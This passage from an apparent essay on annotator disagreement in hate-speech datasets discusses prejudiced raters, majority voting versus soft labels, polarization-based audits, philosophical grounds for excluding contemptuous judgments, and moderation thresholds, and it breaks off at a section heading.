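Workers with high scores for authoritarianism labeled more content "sexist". Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because authoritarian attitudes are associated with "benevolent" sexism, which casts women in traditional roles that look flattering. An objectionable attitude can therefore make a rater stricter as well as more lenient. The effect is harder to trust, however, because it appeared only among workers with high scores and not among those with very high scores.

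*Whose truth is it anyway* reports an experiment in the Netherlands, with a close replication in the United States, in which raters' ideology and political knowledge could interfere with their judgments of political stances. This is some reason to expect that raters' attitudes affect tasks other than spotting hate speech.

A large reanalysis looks less favorable at first. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examined datasets of harmful language with a statistical model that discounts small and uncertain effects. The model also gave each rater a personal baseline, so that a few unusually strict people couldn't make a whole group look strict. In the two datasets it analyzed in full, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect on its own. Most of the remaining effects came from the wording of the posts, such as the number of hateful words.

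This doesn't contradict Sap and colleagues. One of the two datasets recorded raters' politics but no racial attitudes. An average over all posts can also hide prejudice. If the same raters are lenient toward attacks on Black people and harsh toward the way Black people write, the two tendencies may cancel out. Maurer and colleagues found that some effects depended on both the rater and the post. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older raters more than younger ones. But the patterns varied considerably between datasets, so a team can't assume that an effect found in one pool of raters will appear in its own.

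### Do classifiers repeat the prejudice?

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, describes a 2019 study of classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American. Raters were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. At least some of the bad labels therefore came from misunderstanding rather than settled hostility.

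Sap and colleagues also ran a small test on Perspective API, a commercial program that scores text for toxicity. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of raters who were high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of raters who were low. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and they call the test a pilot. They take the difference as a sign that the program underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts. But a correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can't show that either set is too low. If the less prejudiced raters called nearly every anti-Black post racist, their ratings would vary little, which alone could weaken the correlation.

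In their second and third studies, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues examined how stereotypes pass from a dataset into classifiers. They used the collection of 27,665 Gab posts from which they had drawn the 56, and estimated society's stereotypes from word patterns in Wikipedia instead of questioning the collection's raters. They counted a group as stereotypically competent if its name tended to appear in contexts similar to those of words about competence.

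In this dataset, the majority of raters were more likely to label a post hateful if it mentioned a group stereotyped as less competent, the reverse of what the earlier participants had done. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues offer two explanations. These raters were trained research assistants, mostly young and liberal, who may have been especially alert to attacks on marginalized groups. Or posts about those groups may have been more often hateful.

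They then trained three types of classifier, all much older than today's models, on the majority labels. They trained each one 100 times on a random 80% of the posts and tested it on the rest. All three wrongly flagged more posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. One flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexual people but only 3% of those that mentioned Buddhists. The hateful posts that the classifiers missed followed no consistent pattern. Two classifiers missed more posts about groups stereotyped as incompetent, while the third missed fewer.

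The false alarms don't prove that the raters were prejudiced. A group's name may appear so often in hateful posts that a classifier learns to treat the name as a sign of hate, even if every label is right. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2018 study that found this problem. Correcting prejudiced labels wouldn't solve it, but adding harmless posts that mention the group to the training data might.

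None of these results comes from a system built to preserve disagreement. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained on majority votes, and Sap and colleagues note that most earlier toxicity datasets recorded one averaged judgment per post. The best evidence that systems pick up prejudice from their training data therefore concerns the standard practice of combining annotators' judgments into one label.

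There is less evidence about perspectivist systems, but the risk is real. Jiang and colleagues gave language models descriptions of raters, including their attitudes, and found that brief, well-structured descriptions could improve the models' predictions of those raters' labels. Using predictions of a sexist rater's labels to moderate a forum would put his sexism into practice. But Lowmanstone and colleagues found that models of individual raters generally predict dissenters less well than people who agree with others, so an isolated bigot may have little influence even on a system that keeps his labels.

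### What changes when most raters are prejudiced

Suppose ten people judge a comment that attacks immigrants. Three are prejudiced against immigrants and label it "not hateful", while the other seven label it "hateful". A majority vote removes the prejudiced view from the training data. A soft label keeps that view at a weight of 30%, and a classifier that learns the soft label will give the comment a 70% chance of being hateful. A site that removes comments scoring above 50% will still remove this one, but a site that removes only those above 80% will leave it up because of the three prejudiced raters. In this case the critics of perspectivism are right that majority vote does better.

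If seven of the ten raters are prejudiced, the majority label is "not hateful", so the comment becomes an example of acceptable speech and the other three raters' objections are lost. A soft label keeps those objections, and the classifier will output a 30% chance that the comment is hateful. A site that sends anything above 20% to a human moderator would catch it. The strongest reply to the charge that perspectivism entrenches prejudice is that majority vote can entrench it more thoroughly by discarding dissent.

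But setting a low threshold doesn't solve the site's problem. Suppose the next comment is a harmless remark in African American English, and three prejudiced raters label it "hateful". Its soft label also gives "hateful" 30%, so a threshold low enough to flag the attack on immigrants will flag this comment too. The minority was right about the attack and wrong about this remark, but both comments have the same percentage, so the team needs to know something about the raters or their reasons to treat them differently.

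The number of raters per comment also matters, because adding raters from the same pool can make majority vote more or less accurate. Suppose that 30% of a large pool is prejudiced, that prejudiced raters always mislabel attacks on immigrants, and that everyone else always labels them correctly. If the team picks three raters at random for each comment, the majority will be wrong on 22% of the attacks. With eleven raters, it will be wrong on 8%. But if 70% of the pool is prejudiced, the majority will be wrong on 78% of the attacks with three raters and 92% with eleven. The soft labels for these attacks will, on average, give the wrong answer a weight of 30% in the first case and 70% in the second, however many raters the team hires.

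Neither method can make up for a badly chosen pool of raters. Majority vote is safer when prejudiced raters are a small minority and the team collects enough labels per comment, while keeping labels separate is safer when prejudice may be common. A team has to know who its raters are to choose between the two methods.

### Who is in the pool?

Crowd workers don't represent the public. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 survey that found American workers on Mechanical Turk to be disproportionately White and young. They also cite a finding that aggregated labels match White raters' labels more closely than those of other raters. A few very active people can also dominate a dataset, since projects often don't limit how much one person may label.

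Researchers who recruit raters at universities get a different kind of narrow pool. The Gab dataset had 18 raters, all psychology research assistants. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in several languages, had 17 raters, all university students or employees, including eight undergraduates in artificial intelligence. Eleven of the 17 said they had never been a target of toxic language. Such raters may be less prejudiced than the average crowd worker, but they may also miss insults that no one has ever aimed at them.

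Sap and colleagues note that some teams have deliberately chosen liberal crowd workers. This probably reduces the number of raters who excuse anti-Black posts, but researchers have found prejudice against African American English even in some datasets whose teams chose liberal raters or gave detailed instructions.

A pool's labels are also hard to predict from its attitudes. The British workers in Jiang and colleagues' study leaned toward neosexism and social dominance, yet by majority vote they marked 503 of the 1,600 posts as sexist or misogynistic, compared with 346 under the original labels. The workers agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance, so carelessness may explain some of the increase.

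Recruiting members of the targeted group can help, but outsiders aren't always more lenient. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the targeted groups and by outsiders. Outsiders rated content targeting Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, so they apparently missed some of the harm. They rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic, so they saw harm that insiders didn't. Differences between groups may also be limited to certain subjects. *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore et al., 2021) found that White and non-White raters differed significantly on tweets about particular racially charged topics.

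Insiders also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies slurs that members of the targeted community have reclaimed, and argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses much of the variety of opinion within a community. A team that hires two gay raters and treats their labels as the view of gay people ignores disagreement within that group, much as majority voting ignores disagreement among all raters. Fazelpour and Fleisher similarly distinguish belonging to a marginalized group from having the understanding that living in its position can provide.

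### Statistical bias and social prejudice

Dataset builders often call a rater "biased" when her labels are unusual, and may delete those labels to clean the data. Fleisig and colleagues argue that this confuses two meanings of the word. In statistics, bias is the difference between what a method gives on average and the true value, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high. In everyday speech, a biased person is prejudiced against someone.

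If a team treats the average label as the truth, a rater whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased by definition, but she isn't necessarily prejudiced. She may belong to the community that a post is about and understand it better than the other raters, in which case the average label may be the prejudiced one. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from "noise".

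Suppose ten people rate how offensive a post is, from 1 to 5. The post contains a coded insult that only two of them recognize. Those two give it a 5, while five others give it a 1 and three give it a 2. The average is 2.1, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are, is about 1.5. The two ratings of 5 are 2.9 points above the average, or 1.9 standard deviations. A common kind of filter deletes ratings that are too far from the average. If the cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations, it will delete only those two, and the average will drop to about 1.4.

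The dataset now looks better by the usual measures because the remaining raters nearly agree, but the team has thrown out the ratings of the only people who understood the post. If it removes raters rather than single ratings, it may also lose those people's judgments of every other post.

The same filter would remove two bigots who excused an insult that everyone else recognized, so filters can seem to work. Distance from the average indicates prejudice only when most of the pool isn't prejudiced, and a team can't tell from the distances whether that is true. Aroyo and Welty's screening rule is less strict because it keeps dissenters who agree with another worker. But it would still exclude someone who was the only person to recognize coded insults, and it would keep two bigots who agreed with each other.

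A team needs information besides the labels to measure prejudice. Sap and colleagues collected some with questionnaires, and they recommend that datasets include raters' attitude scores. But people may hide their prejudices on a questionnaire or be unaware of them. Even with an accurate score, the team still has to decide whether to exclude a prejudiced rater, discount her labels on some topics or just report what it found.

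### Can separate labels help auditors find prejudice?

Suppose seven of ten raters label a comment about immigrants "not hateful", and the three who disagree are the only immigrants in the group. An auditor who sees only the majority label has no reason to review the comment. If she has each rater's label and some information about the raters, she can see who disagreed and check whether the same split occurs on similar comments.

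*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) presents a method for this. It starts from a measure of polarization, the extent to which ratings form separate clusters. The auditor draws a bar chart of the ratings and finds the tallest bar. If opinion is concentrated in one place, the bars get shorter on either side of it. Polarization is the largest increase in height from one bar to the next, moving away from the tallest bar, divided by the tallest bar's height. If seven raters choose 1 and three choose 5, the largest increase is three and the tallest bar is seven, so polarization is 3/7, or 0.43. An even split between 1 and 5 gives the maximum of 1.

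The auditor then calculates polarization within each group of raters. In a simulated example with a misogynistic comment, polarization was 0.62 among all raters but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so most of the division was between women and men. To check that this isn't a coincidence, the auditor compares the result with those from random groups of the same sizes.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos applied the method to four datasets, including Sap and colleagues', and found that gender and race consistently helped to explain polarization. In two datasets with only five or six raters per comment, some comments remained polarized however they grouped the raters. They suspect that these comments had too few raters to include the group that would have explained the split, and estimate that 20 per comment are usually enough. Their measure also needs at least three people in a group, but Sap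 and colleagues assigned only two Black raters to each post in their second experiment. A dataset can therefore preserve every label and still have too few per comment for an audit.

Combining ratings across many comments doesn't necessarily solve this. If women find one comment toxic and men find a different one toxic, both groups' combined ratings will be split, which hides the difference between them.

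An audit also can't show which side is prejudiced. When men and women disagree about a comment, the auditor still has to read it and decide which judgment is better. She needs personal information about the raters too, which may threaten their privacy, especially if it includes their racial attitudes.

Keeping raters' labels separate won't reveal a prejudice that every rater shares, because their labels will agree. An auditor can sometimes find it by testing the finished system. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes researchers who ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity scorer and found that many of the drag queens' accounts scored more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers found this without seeing the raters' labels, but they would have needed those labels to find out whether the raters were to blame.

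## Which perspectives should count, and who decides?

Perspectivists disagree about what a team should do with prejudiced labels in its dataset. Some would keep everything. *Perspectives in Play* (2025), for example, describes an approach that preserves all annotations to avoid suppressing minority views. Others favor bounding, which means setting explicit limits on which raters, judgments or reasons may influence a system. A team could base those limits on raters' competence, how much the outcome affects them, the quality of their reasons, or whether their judgments respect other people's rights and equal standing.

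Suppose a town's online forum asks ten raters whether it should leave up this comment about the local hospital: "Immigrants can wait outside until everyone else has been treated." Six say yes and four say no. Dan and two others say yes because they think immigrants matter less than other people. Erin finds the comment repugnant, but she and the remaining two say yes because they think people should be free to argue for bad policies.

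### What a bound can exclude

The forum could exclude Dan, his judgment of this comment, or only his reason for that judgment. It must also decide whether to delete what it excludes or keep it without letting it influence the system.

| | Delete from the record | Keep, but remove the influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person** | Delete everything Dan labeled | Store Dan's labels but train without them |
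| **A judgment** | Delete his label for this comment | Store the label with a weight of zero |
| **A reason** | Delete his explanation | Ask him to judge again without relying on that reason |

The choice can change the result. If the forum ignores the three labels that rest on contempt, a 6–4 vote for leaving the comment up becomes a 4–3 vote for removing it. If it asks those three people to judge again, one might agree with Erin while the other two offer no new judgment, and the vote would be tied at 4–4.

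Excluding Dan altogether discards his labels on subjects where his opinion of immigrants is irrelevant. It also encourages raters to hide their attitudes, since they could lose paid work by revealing them. Excluding only individual judgments avoids most of these problems, but the forum then has to identify which ones to exclude.

Deleting a rater's records is harder to justify than removing their influence, because nobody can check an exclusion once the team has deleted the evidence. Deleting Dan's explanation while keeping his label would be the worst choice, since his label would then look exactly like Erin's. A team may still have to delete some records, for instance to protect raters' privacy.

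### Competence and standpoint theory

The most familiar rule is to count people who can answer the question competently. A hospital asks radiologists instead of passersby to read scans because a label is useful evidence only if the rater does better than guessing. Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum of labeling practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven" and say every task requires choosing a point on it. They also count lived experience as a form of expertise.

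Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy, explains why experience might count. Fazelpour and Fleisher say that its supporters share three claims:

- **Situated knowledge:** What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. These affect the concepts and habits of attention that people use to interpret evidence, as well as the evidence they come across.
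- **Achievement:** A standpoint is a set of such resources that people develop together by thinking critically about oppression and resisting it.
- **Epistemic advantage:** The standpoint of a marginalized group can give those who have it better knowledge of some subjects.

In one of Fazelpour and Fleisher's examples, a Black woman with such a standpoint recognizes that "Strong Black Woman", which sounds like praise, can be a harmful stereotype. A team looking for insults of this kind has good reason to give her label extra weight.

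On the achievement claim, belonging to a group isn't enough to have its standpoint. Members are more likely than outsiders to develop it, but a member who has never taken part in this kind of reflection may lack it, and an outsider can acquire it by working through the issues with members. A team that recruits by race or gender alone may therefore miss the insight it wanted and still be confident that it included the right people. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups.

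Their recommendation creates a problem when members of a group disagree with its advocates. Suppose activists consider a reclaimed slur degrading and a gay rater considers it harmless. If the team treats acceptance of the activists' analysis as a sign of competence, it will count her disagreement as evidence of incompetence. It would be safer to test raters on narrower questions, such as what a coded insult means to the people who use it. Fazelpour and Fleisher also mention a weaker claim that skeptics of standpoint theory can accept, that people in different social positions have different evidence. Immigrants, for example, have probably seen more abuse of immigrants than most people have.

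Expertise affects labels. In 2016, Zeerak Waseem compared crowd workers' hate speech labels for Twitter posts with those of experts, who were feminist and antiracist activists. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite the study as evidence of significant disagreement between the two groups. The crowd workers were more likely to call a post hate speech, so knowing more about the subject evidently doesn't just make people stricter. Classifiers trained on the experts' labels performed better. But this may only mean that the experts were more consistent, because a classifier can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct rule.

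Demographic information is a poor substitute for testing competence. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which race helped predict disagreement about hate speech but gender and education did not. Raters' social media use and their opinions about whether toxic content was a problem improved the predictions a great deal. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites evidence that models that improve when given information about raters have often learned individual habits rather than patterns shared by a demographic group. Lowmanstone and colleagues model raters from their labeling behavior, partly because of concerns about predicting people's behavior from demographic data.

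By contrast, *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* treats disagreement that follows partisanship, race or gender as a genuine difference in evaluation and recommends using raters' characteristics in predictions. Both kinds of model only predict raters' labels, so neither measures competence.

Competence is also a poor basis for deciding how much hostility the forum should tolerate. An expert may know better than anyone what a comment implies and how such comments have affected immigrants, but that doesn't entitle her to set the rules for everyone else. Fleisig and colleagues say that when a community sets its norms, all its members' views matter.

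### Being affected by the outcome

A team could instead count the views of the people the system's decisions will affect, perhaps giving more weight to those with more at stake. The justification is fairness, since people who have to live under a rule should have some say in it, whether or not they are experts. Fleisig and colleagues note that a model's decisions don't affect everyone equally, and that averaging labels ignores this.

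This works well for a forum's policy on swearing, where the obvious people to ask are the members who would have to read the swearing and those whose posts would be removed. It also gives a team a reason to deliberately recruit people from small groups. If immigrants are 2% of the forum's members, a random sample of ten people will include no immigrants about 82% of the time, and a sample of 50 will include none about 36% of the time. Fleisig and colleagues suggest recruiting extra raters from groups that a sample might otherwise underrepresent. They also warn that collecting opinions can place an undue burden on minorities, especially if they get little in return. Immigrants, for example, might have to read hundreds of attacks on immigrants so that a company can improve its product.

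How much people have at stake is a bad guide to whose answers should count on factual questions. A patient has more at stake in her scan than anyone else, but she probably can't read it. Choosing labelers by their stakes also wouldn't exclude Dan, who has a stake because he uses the hospital and would wait longer if it treated immigrants equally.

The forum might therefore count only legitimate stakes, but then it has to decide which stakes are legitimate. In *Laundering preferences*, the philosopher Goodin (2010) asks what to do about preferences so perverse that they "forfeit any right to our respect". He describes a similar difficulty in John Stuart Mill's defense of a private sphere free from interference. If the sphere includes only actions that affect nobody else, it is empty, because every action affects someone. Mill avoided this by considering only effects on interests that ought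 to count as rights. But Goodin points out that we then can't use the private sphere to work out which rights people have, because its definition already depends on them. Similarly, the forum can't exclude Dan for lacking a legitimate stake until it has decided whether his wish to go ahead of immigrants is legitimate.

### The quality of the reasons

Dan and Erin gave the same label for very different reasons, so the forum could ask for reasons and, as Fazelpour and Fleisher propose, discount labels that rest on bad ones. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that people who expect disagreement have a reason to find better evidence and examine the other side's case more carefully. They cite research in which groups did better on logic problems when their members disagreed. If the forum weighs reasons, one immigrant's well-supported judgment could count for more than nine careless ones, even if some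 came from experts.

The rule works best when a rater has made a factual mistake. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi distinguishes people's manifest preferences, which appear in their behavior, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. If a rater said yes because of a false rumor that the hospital already treats immigrants first, this distinction supports correcting her belief and asking her again.

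The rule works badly for people who judge well but have trouble explaining their judgments. An immigrant may write only "this scares me", while a practiced bigot writes a clear paragraph about hospital budgets. Dan may also learn that the forum discounts his reason and give Erin's instead, so the forum would exclude only the bigots who are honest about their reasons.

Goodin is more hopeful about the pressure to give respectable reasons. He argues that people who make decisions together tend to "launder" their preferences, expressing the public-spirited ones and suppressing the selfish ones. He cites anthropologists who observed meetings about public works in Thai villages. The villagers' votes differed substantially from how they had said they would vote, and community-oriented values became more important as the discussion went on. If Dan had to defend his label to his neighbors, he might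 change his mind as well as his wording. But most raters work alone, so they don't face this pressure.

### Rights and equal standing

Suppose Dan is well informed, has a stake in the decision and honestly says he thinks immigrants matter less. To exclude his judgment, the forum needs a moral rule about the content of judgments. For example, the forum could decide that a judgment shouldn't influence the system if it depends on denying someone's rights or equal standing.

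Perspectivists have good reason to accept such a rule. They defend minority views partly because they believe everyone deserves a hearing as an equal, so they don't have to give weight to Dan's view that some people aren't equals. The rule rightly excludes his judgment and keeps Erin's, although both want the comment to stay.

The rule is much harder to apply when both sides appeal to equality. Suppose the forum asks raters whether a sermon that calls gay relationships sinful is acceptable. A gay rater may say that counting the "acceptable" labels denies her equal standing. A religious rater who supports equal legal rights for gay people may say that excluding his label denies him equal standing. For comments about abortion, the rule may be useless, since people disagree about whether a fetus has equal standing.

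In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished disagreements that a free society should expect from views it needn't accommodate. He argued that free people who reason carefully will keep disagreeing about religion and morality, because the evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague and people's experiences differ. He called this reasonable pluralism. He defined reasonable people as those willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation as free and equal citizens, and to keep to those terms if others do.

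Erin and the raters who want the comment removed can both be reasonable, as can people on both sides of the dispute about the sermon. Dan's view isn't reasonable in this sense because it denies that immigrants are equals. He keeps his rights to speak and vote, but a society doesn't have to justify its basic laws in terms he would accept. Similarly, the forum could keep Dan as a member but give his label no weight.

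This use of Rawls goes well beyond his subject. He wrote about the basic laws of a state and its citizens, not about websites, and some immigrants aren't citizens. Critics can also object that he built a moral commitment to equality into the word "reasonable". Even for people who accept that commitment, his test leaves most labeling disputes open, because reasonable people can disagree about nearly any borderline comment.

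### Should contempt count as a preference?

Philosophers have also asked whether a society must give weight to everything its members want. Their answers apply best to questions about what a system should do. When Dan says that the forum should leave the comment up, he is close to expressing a preference. If the question were whether the comment attacks immigrants, he would be making a claim, and the problem would be that his contempt might lead him to misjudge the comment.

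Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what you get yourself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose an immigrant and a citizen equally need the last hospital bed. They are tied if we count only what each wants for himself. But if we also count the preferences of three bystanders who think immigrants deserve less, the citizen wins, even though nobody's medical need has changed. According to Goodin, Dworkin wanted rights to prevent decisions that external preferences were likely to have produced, because such decisions violate people's right to equal concern and respect. Dan's preference about how the town should treat immigrants is clearly external, so if contempt like his might decide what the town does, a right should protect the immigrants.

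But sympathy is external too, so three bystanders who feel sorry for the immigrant would break the tie the other way. The economist Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore both altruistic and malicious concern for others' welfare when it makes people's preferences diverge from their own welfare. If the forum applied this strictly, it would lose most of its labels, because raters usually judge comments that they didn't write and that aren't about them. It would have to discard Erin's concern for other people's freedom to speak along with Dan's contempt. Dworkin's solution avoids this by limiting what a majority can decide instead of deleting everyone's external preferences.

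Harsanyi excludes less. As a utilitarian, he measures how good an outcome is for society by averaging how well it satisfies each person's preferences, with equal weight for everyone. Suppose an abusive comment gives 1,000 hostile readers one unit of satisfaction each and takes 50 units from each of ten immigrants. The gain is 1,000 and the loss is 500, so the comment would count as a net benefit. Harsanyi rejects this result because he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation, even when they are someone's true preferences. Without the readers' malicious pleasure, only the loss of 500 remains.

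He argues that our duties to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, which can't oblige us to help one person hurt another out of malice. Someone who feels malice still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", so Dan's other labels would still count, as would any other reason he has for leaving the comment up.

Harsanyi's fellow utilitarian J. J. C. Smart disagreed with excluding such preferences, and Harsanyi's list causes problems. Dan may feel no malice and only want a shorter wait. If an immigrant wants the comment removed because she resents people who abuse immigrants, Harsanyi's rule seems to discount her preference. He acknowledges that the philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion. Harsanyi doesn't give one either, though he says a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward.

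### Laundering preferences

Goodin tries to justify excluding nasty preferences by appealing to people's own preferences. He first distinguishes output filters from input filters. An output filter blocks certain decisions, whatever people want. The forum would be using one if it always removed threats, however the raters voted. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the decision, as the forum would do if it gave Dan's label no weight.

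He sees rights mainly as output filters and thinks they are insufficient. In his view, counting a degrading preference disrespects the people it degrades, even if a right then prevents it from having any effect. If so, the forum wrongs immigrants by counting Dan's label even when other raters outvote him. This is a good argument against giving Dan's label influence, but it doesn't show that the forum must delete the label.

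Goodin gives five grounds for an input filter. People's choices may misrepresent what they really want, for instance because they are misinformed. They may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same. Some people have preferences they wish they didn't have. Some preferences conflict with what a person's deeper preferences imply. Finally, if sympathy is our reason for satisfying people's preferences, it can't require us to satisfy preferences for cruelty.

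Some of these grounds could apply to Dan. If he is ashamed of his contempt, the forum respects his wishes by ignoring it. If he belongs to a small church that his neighbors despise, he may gladly accept a rule that discounts everyone's contempt. But a proud bigot from a secure majority may have nothing to gain from that rule.

For committed sadists, Goodin has a more ingenious argument, based on Jon Elster's account of Hegel's "master-slave paradox". A sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes the man's greater dignity. His pleasure depends on that recognition, so he implicitly wants public policy to respect human dignity. This may be true of some sadists, but Dan doesn't want to humiliate anyone. He could be happy if the hospital stopped serving immigrants and he never thought about them again. Goodin concedes that we may want to exclude more preferences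 than these arguments justify excluding, and that we would then have to rely on ideals independent of what people want.

### Do bounds assume the answer?

If some bounds have to rest on independent ideals, a critic can object that they are circular:

1. A team asks raters which comments are hateful because it doesn't want to decide this itself.
2. To exclude labels that express contempt, it has to recognize them.
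3. It can't recognize them without already deciding which comments are hateful.
4. The bound therefore assumes the answer that the raters were supposed to provide.

This counts against some bounds on which perspectives to include. If the forum excluded everyone who wanted to leave up an attack on immigrants, it would exclude Erin too. The remaining four raters would all agree, but only because the forum had removed everyone who disagreed.

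But the third step isn't always true. A judge can dismiss a juror who says he would never convict anyone of attacking an immigrant, even if she doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty. Similarly, the forum can exclude Dan's label because he has explained that he considers immigrants less important. It doesn't have to decide first whether the comment should stay. The principle that people are equals doesn't settle that question, since Erin accepts it and still wants to leave the comment up.

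A team can also look for contempt by giving raters the same comment about different groups. If Dan accepts "immigrants can wait outside" but objects to "pensioners can wait outside", he may be applying a double standard. But the same sentence can be more threatening to a group with a history of persecution, so treating the two comments differently is sometimes correct.

Even if a bound doesn't assume the answer for a particular comment, it may still assume a moral principle that some raters reject. This remains a problem if we follow Harsanyi's suggestion and choose between moral rules as if we had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. We might end up as Dan, with all his tastes and attitudes, so the thought experiment doesn't by itself exclude his contempt. Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences by a separate appeal to sympathy, and he admits that reason alone can't prove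 that everyone must accept a humanitarian morality. It can show only what follows for people who want to serve humanity's common interests.

The forum therefore can't prove to Dan that his contempt shouldn't count, but it can say openly that it assumed people are equal and didn't derive this from the labels. It can also report the result with and without the bound. In the hospital example, excluding the three contemptuous labels reverses the majority, so the forum shouldn't present removing the comment as simply what its raters wanted.

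### Who sets the bounds?

Someone who accepts all this may still worry about gatekeeping, because whoever sets the bounds can silence other people. A company could call its critics incompetent, and a government could treat criticism of officials as an attack on the officials' rights. Raters are unlikely to know this has happened, since they usually don't see what a team does with their labels.

Fleisig and colleagues argue that teams already limit which perspectives count but usually leave those limits implicit. Practitioners' accounts support this. Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, summarizes a study based on a survey of 44 machine-learning practitioners and 16 interviews. The practitioners often chose raters by language or location and rarely considered what raters knew from experience. Many knew little about their raters because they recruited them through outside platforms. Some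 resolved inconsistent labels themselves because of business pressure. In making these choices, practitioners were deciding whose judgment counted, even if they saw this as quality control.

Even a project that preserves every annotation has to choose whom to invite and which answers to offer. Munir and colleagues describe "ground truth" as the product of deliberate and often invisible choices. Fleisig and colleagues argue that when nobody states these choices, the resulting limits are hard to locate and contest, and may be hard to change even when clearly unfair. They recommend that teams document how they selected and filtered raters, how many items each rater labeled, what moral limits they imposed and why they discarded any data.

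This answers critics who think that bounding introduces gatekeeping into an otherwise open process. It doesn't show that any particular bound is fair or that the right people chose it. An explicit bound can even be worse than an implicit one. A team that consistently applies a written rule against an opinion may remove that opinion completely, while a vague habit would have let some of it through. Publishing the rule may also make it look more legitimate than it is.

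Involving the people affected would help, but someone first has to decide who they are. A town forum might leave this to elected moderators, and a hospital to a medical board. A company that labels data for customers in fifty countries probably has nothing comparable. Including people in the design of a dataset can also forestall demands for more radical change, a point Fleisig and colleagues cite from Anna Lauren Hoffmann. For example, the town's immigrants might not want the forum to automate moderation at all, but they can't express that by labeling comments.

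Some communities may already have better ways to share these decisions. Munir and colleagues say that regional conferences, workshops and practitioner literature increasingly document community-led practices, but that their review underrepresents these sources.

People can contest an explicit bound only if they know about it and can get someone to change it. Immigrants on the town's forum are unlikely to read a dataset's documentation, so the forum would have to tell its members which kinds of judgment it discounts. It would also have to let both Dan and the immigrants appeal to someone who didn't write the rule, and keep the discounted labels so that it could restore them after a successful appeal.

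## What should a system do when it must give one answer?

A forum can store ten labels for a comment, but it can only remove the comment or leave it up, perhaps with a warning. Critics therefore say that preserving raters' views just postpones aggregation, because someone still has to turn the ten labels into one decision, and the outvoted raters are overruled as they would have been under a majority vote.

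The critics are right that someone has to decide, but the decision can be better if it is made later. Gordon, Patel and colleagues point out in *Jury Learning* (2022) that developers often rely on datasets they didn't collect. Whoever combined the labels may have known nothing about how other people would use them. A support group for cancer patients and a forum for heavy metal fans could then end up with the same verdict on every swearword. If the dataset keeps each annotator's label, each forum can choose a rule that suits its members, publish it, and change it if they object. Fleisig and colleagues similarly argue that an explicit decision rule is easier to contest than a majority vote that a team uses by default.

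Keeping the labels doesn't guarantee these benefits. A forum can collect the labels carefully and then take a majority vote without telling anyone. Fleisig and colleagues note that even perspectivist models typically produce a single output, and that researchers have few ways to judge it other than comparing it with the majority label.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose again that four of ten raters call a comment hateful, and that the forum considers leaving up a hateful comment three times as bad as removing a harmless one. If p is the probability that the comment is hateful, leaving it up has an expected harm of 3p and removing it has an expected harm of 1 − p. The forum should remove the comment when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.25. If it uses the raters' 0.4 as p, the expected harm is 1.2 for leaving the comment up and 0.6 for removing it, so it should remove the comment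 even though most raters called it "not hateful".

A history forum might instead consider a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed hateful comment. Its threshold would be 0.8, and the same comment would stay. Neither forum could apply its rule if the dataset recorded only the label "not hateful".

However, 0.4 is the share of raters who called the comment hateful, not the probability that it is hateful. Under the assumptions used earlier, that probability is about 16% if all ten raters are equally reliable, so the comment should stay, but about 96% if the four dissenters know more, so it should go. A forum that compares 0.4 with its threshold will remove the comment in both cases, which is a mistake in the first case because 16% is below the threshold.

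If the raters agree about what the comment says and whom it will hurt, and disagree only about whether a forum should tolerate it, there may be no fact for the 0.4 to estimate. The threshold of 0.25 is then a voting rule that lets any three of ten raters get a comment removed.

That rule may still be a good one, but the forum needs a different argument for it. The forum could argue that each of the four people who object loses three units if the comment stays, while each of the other six loses one unit if the forum removes it. The total loss is 12 units if the comment stays and 6 if it doesn't, so the forum should remove it. This argument compares burdens on people instead of how bad each kind of mistake is, and it assumes that the ten raters resemble the forum's readers. It also favors people who take offense easily, including those who are offended by a gay couple's wedding photo.

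The rule is also erratic with only ten raters. If 20% of all readers object to a comment, it should stay, but there is about a 32% chance that at least three of ten randomly chosen raters will object.

Raters may also have already considered the harm a verdict could do. Balagopalan and colleagues suggested that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. If a rater answers "not hateful" because she doesn't want to punish the writer of a borderline remark, and the forum then raises its threshold to avoid wrongful removals, the forum counts the same harm twice.

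### When the parts and the whole get different majorities

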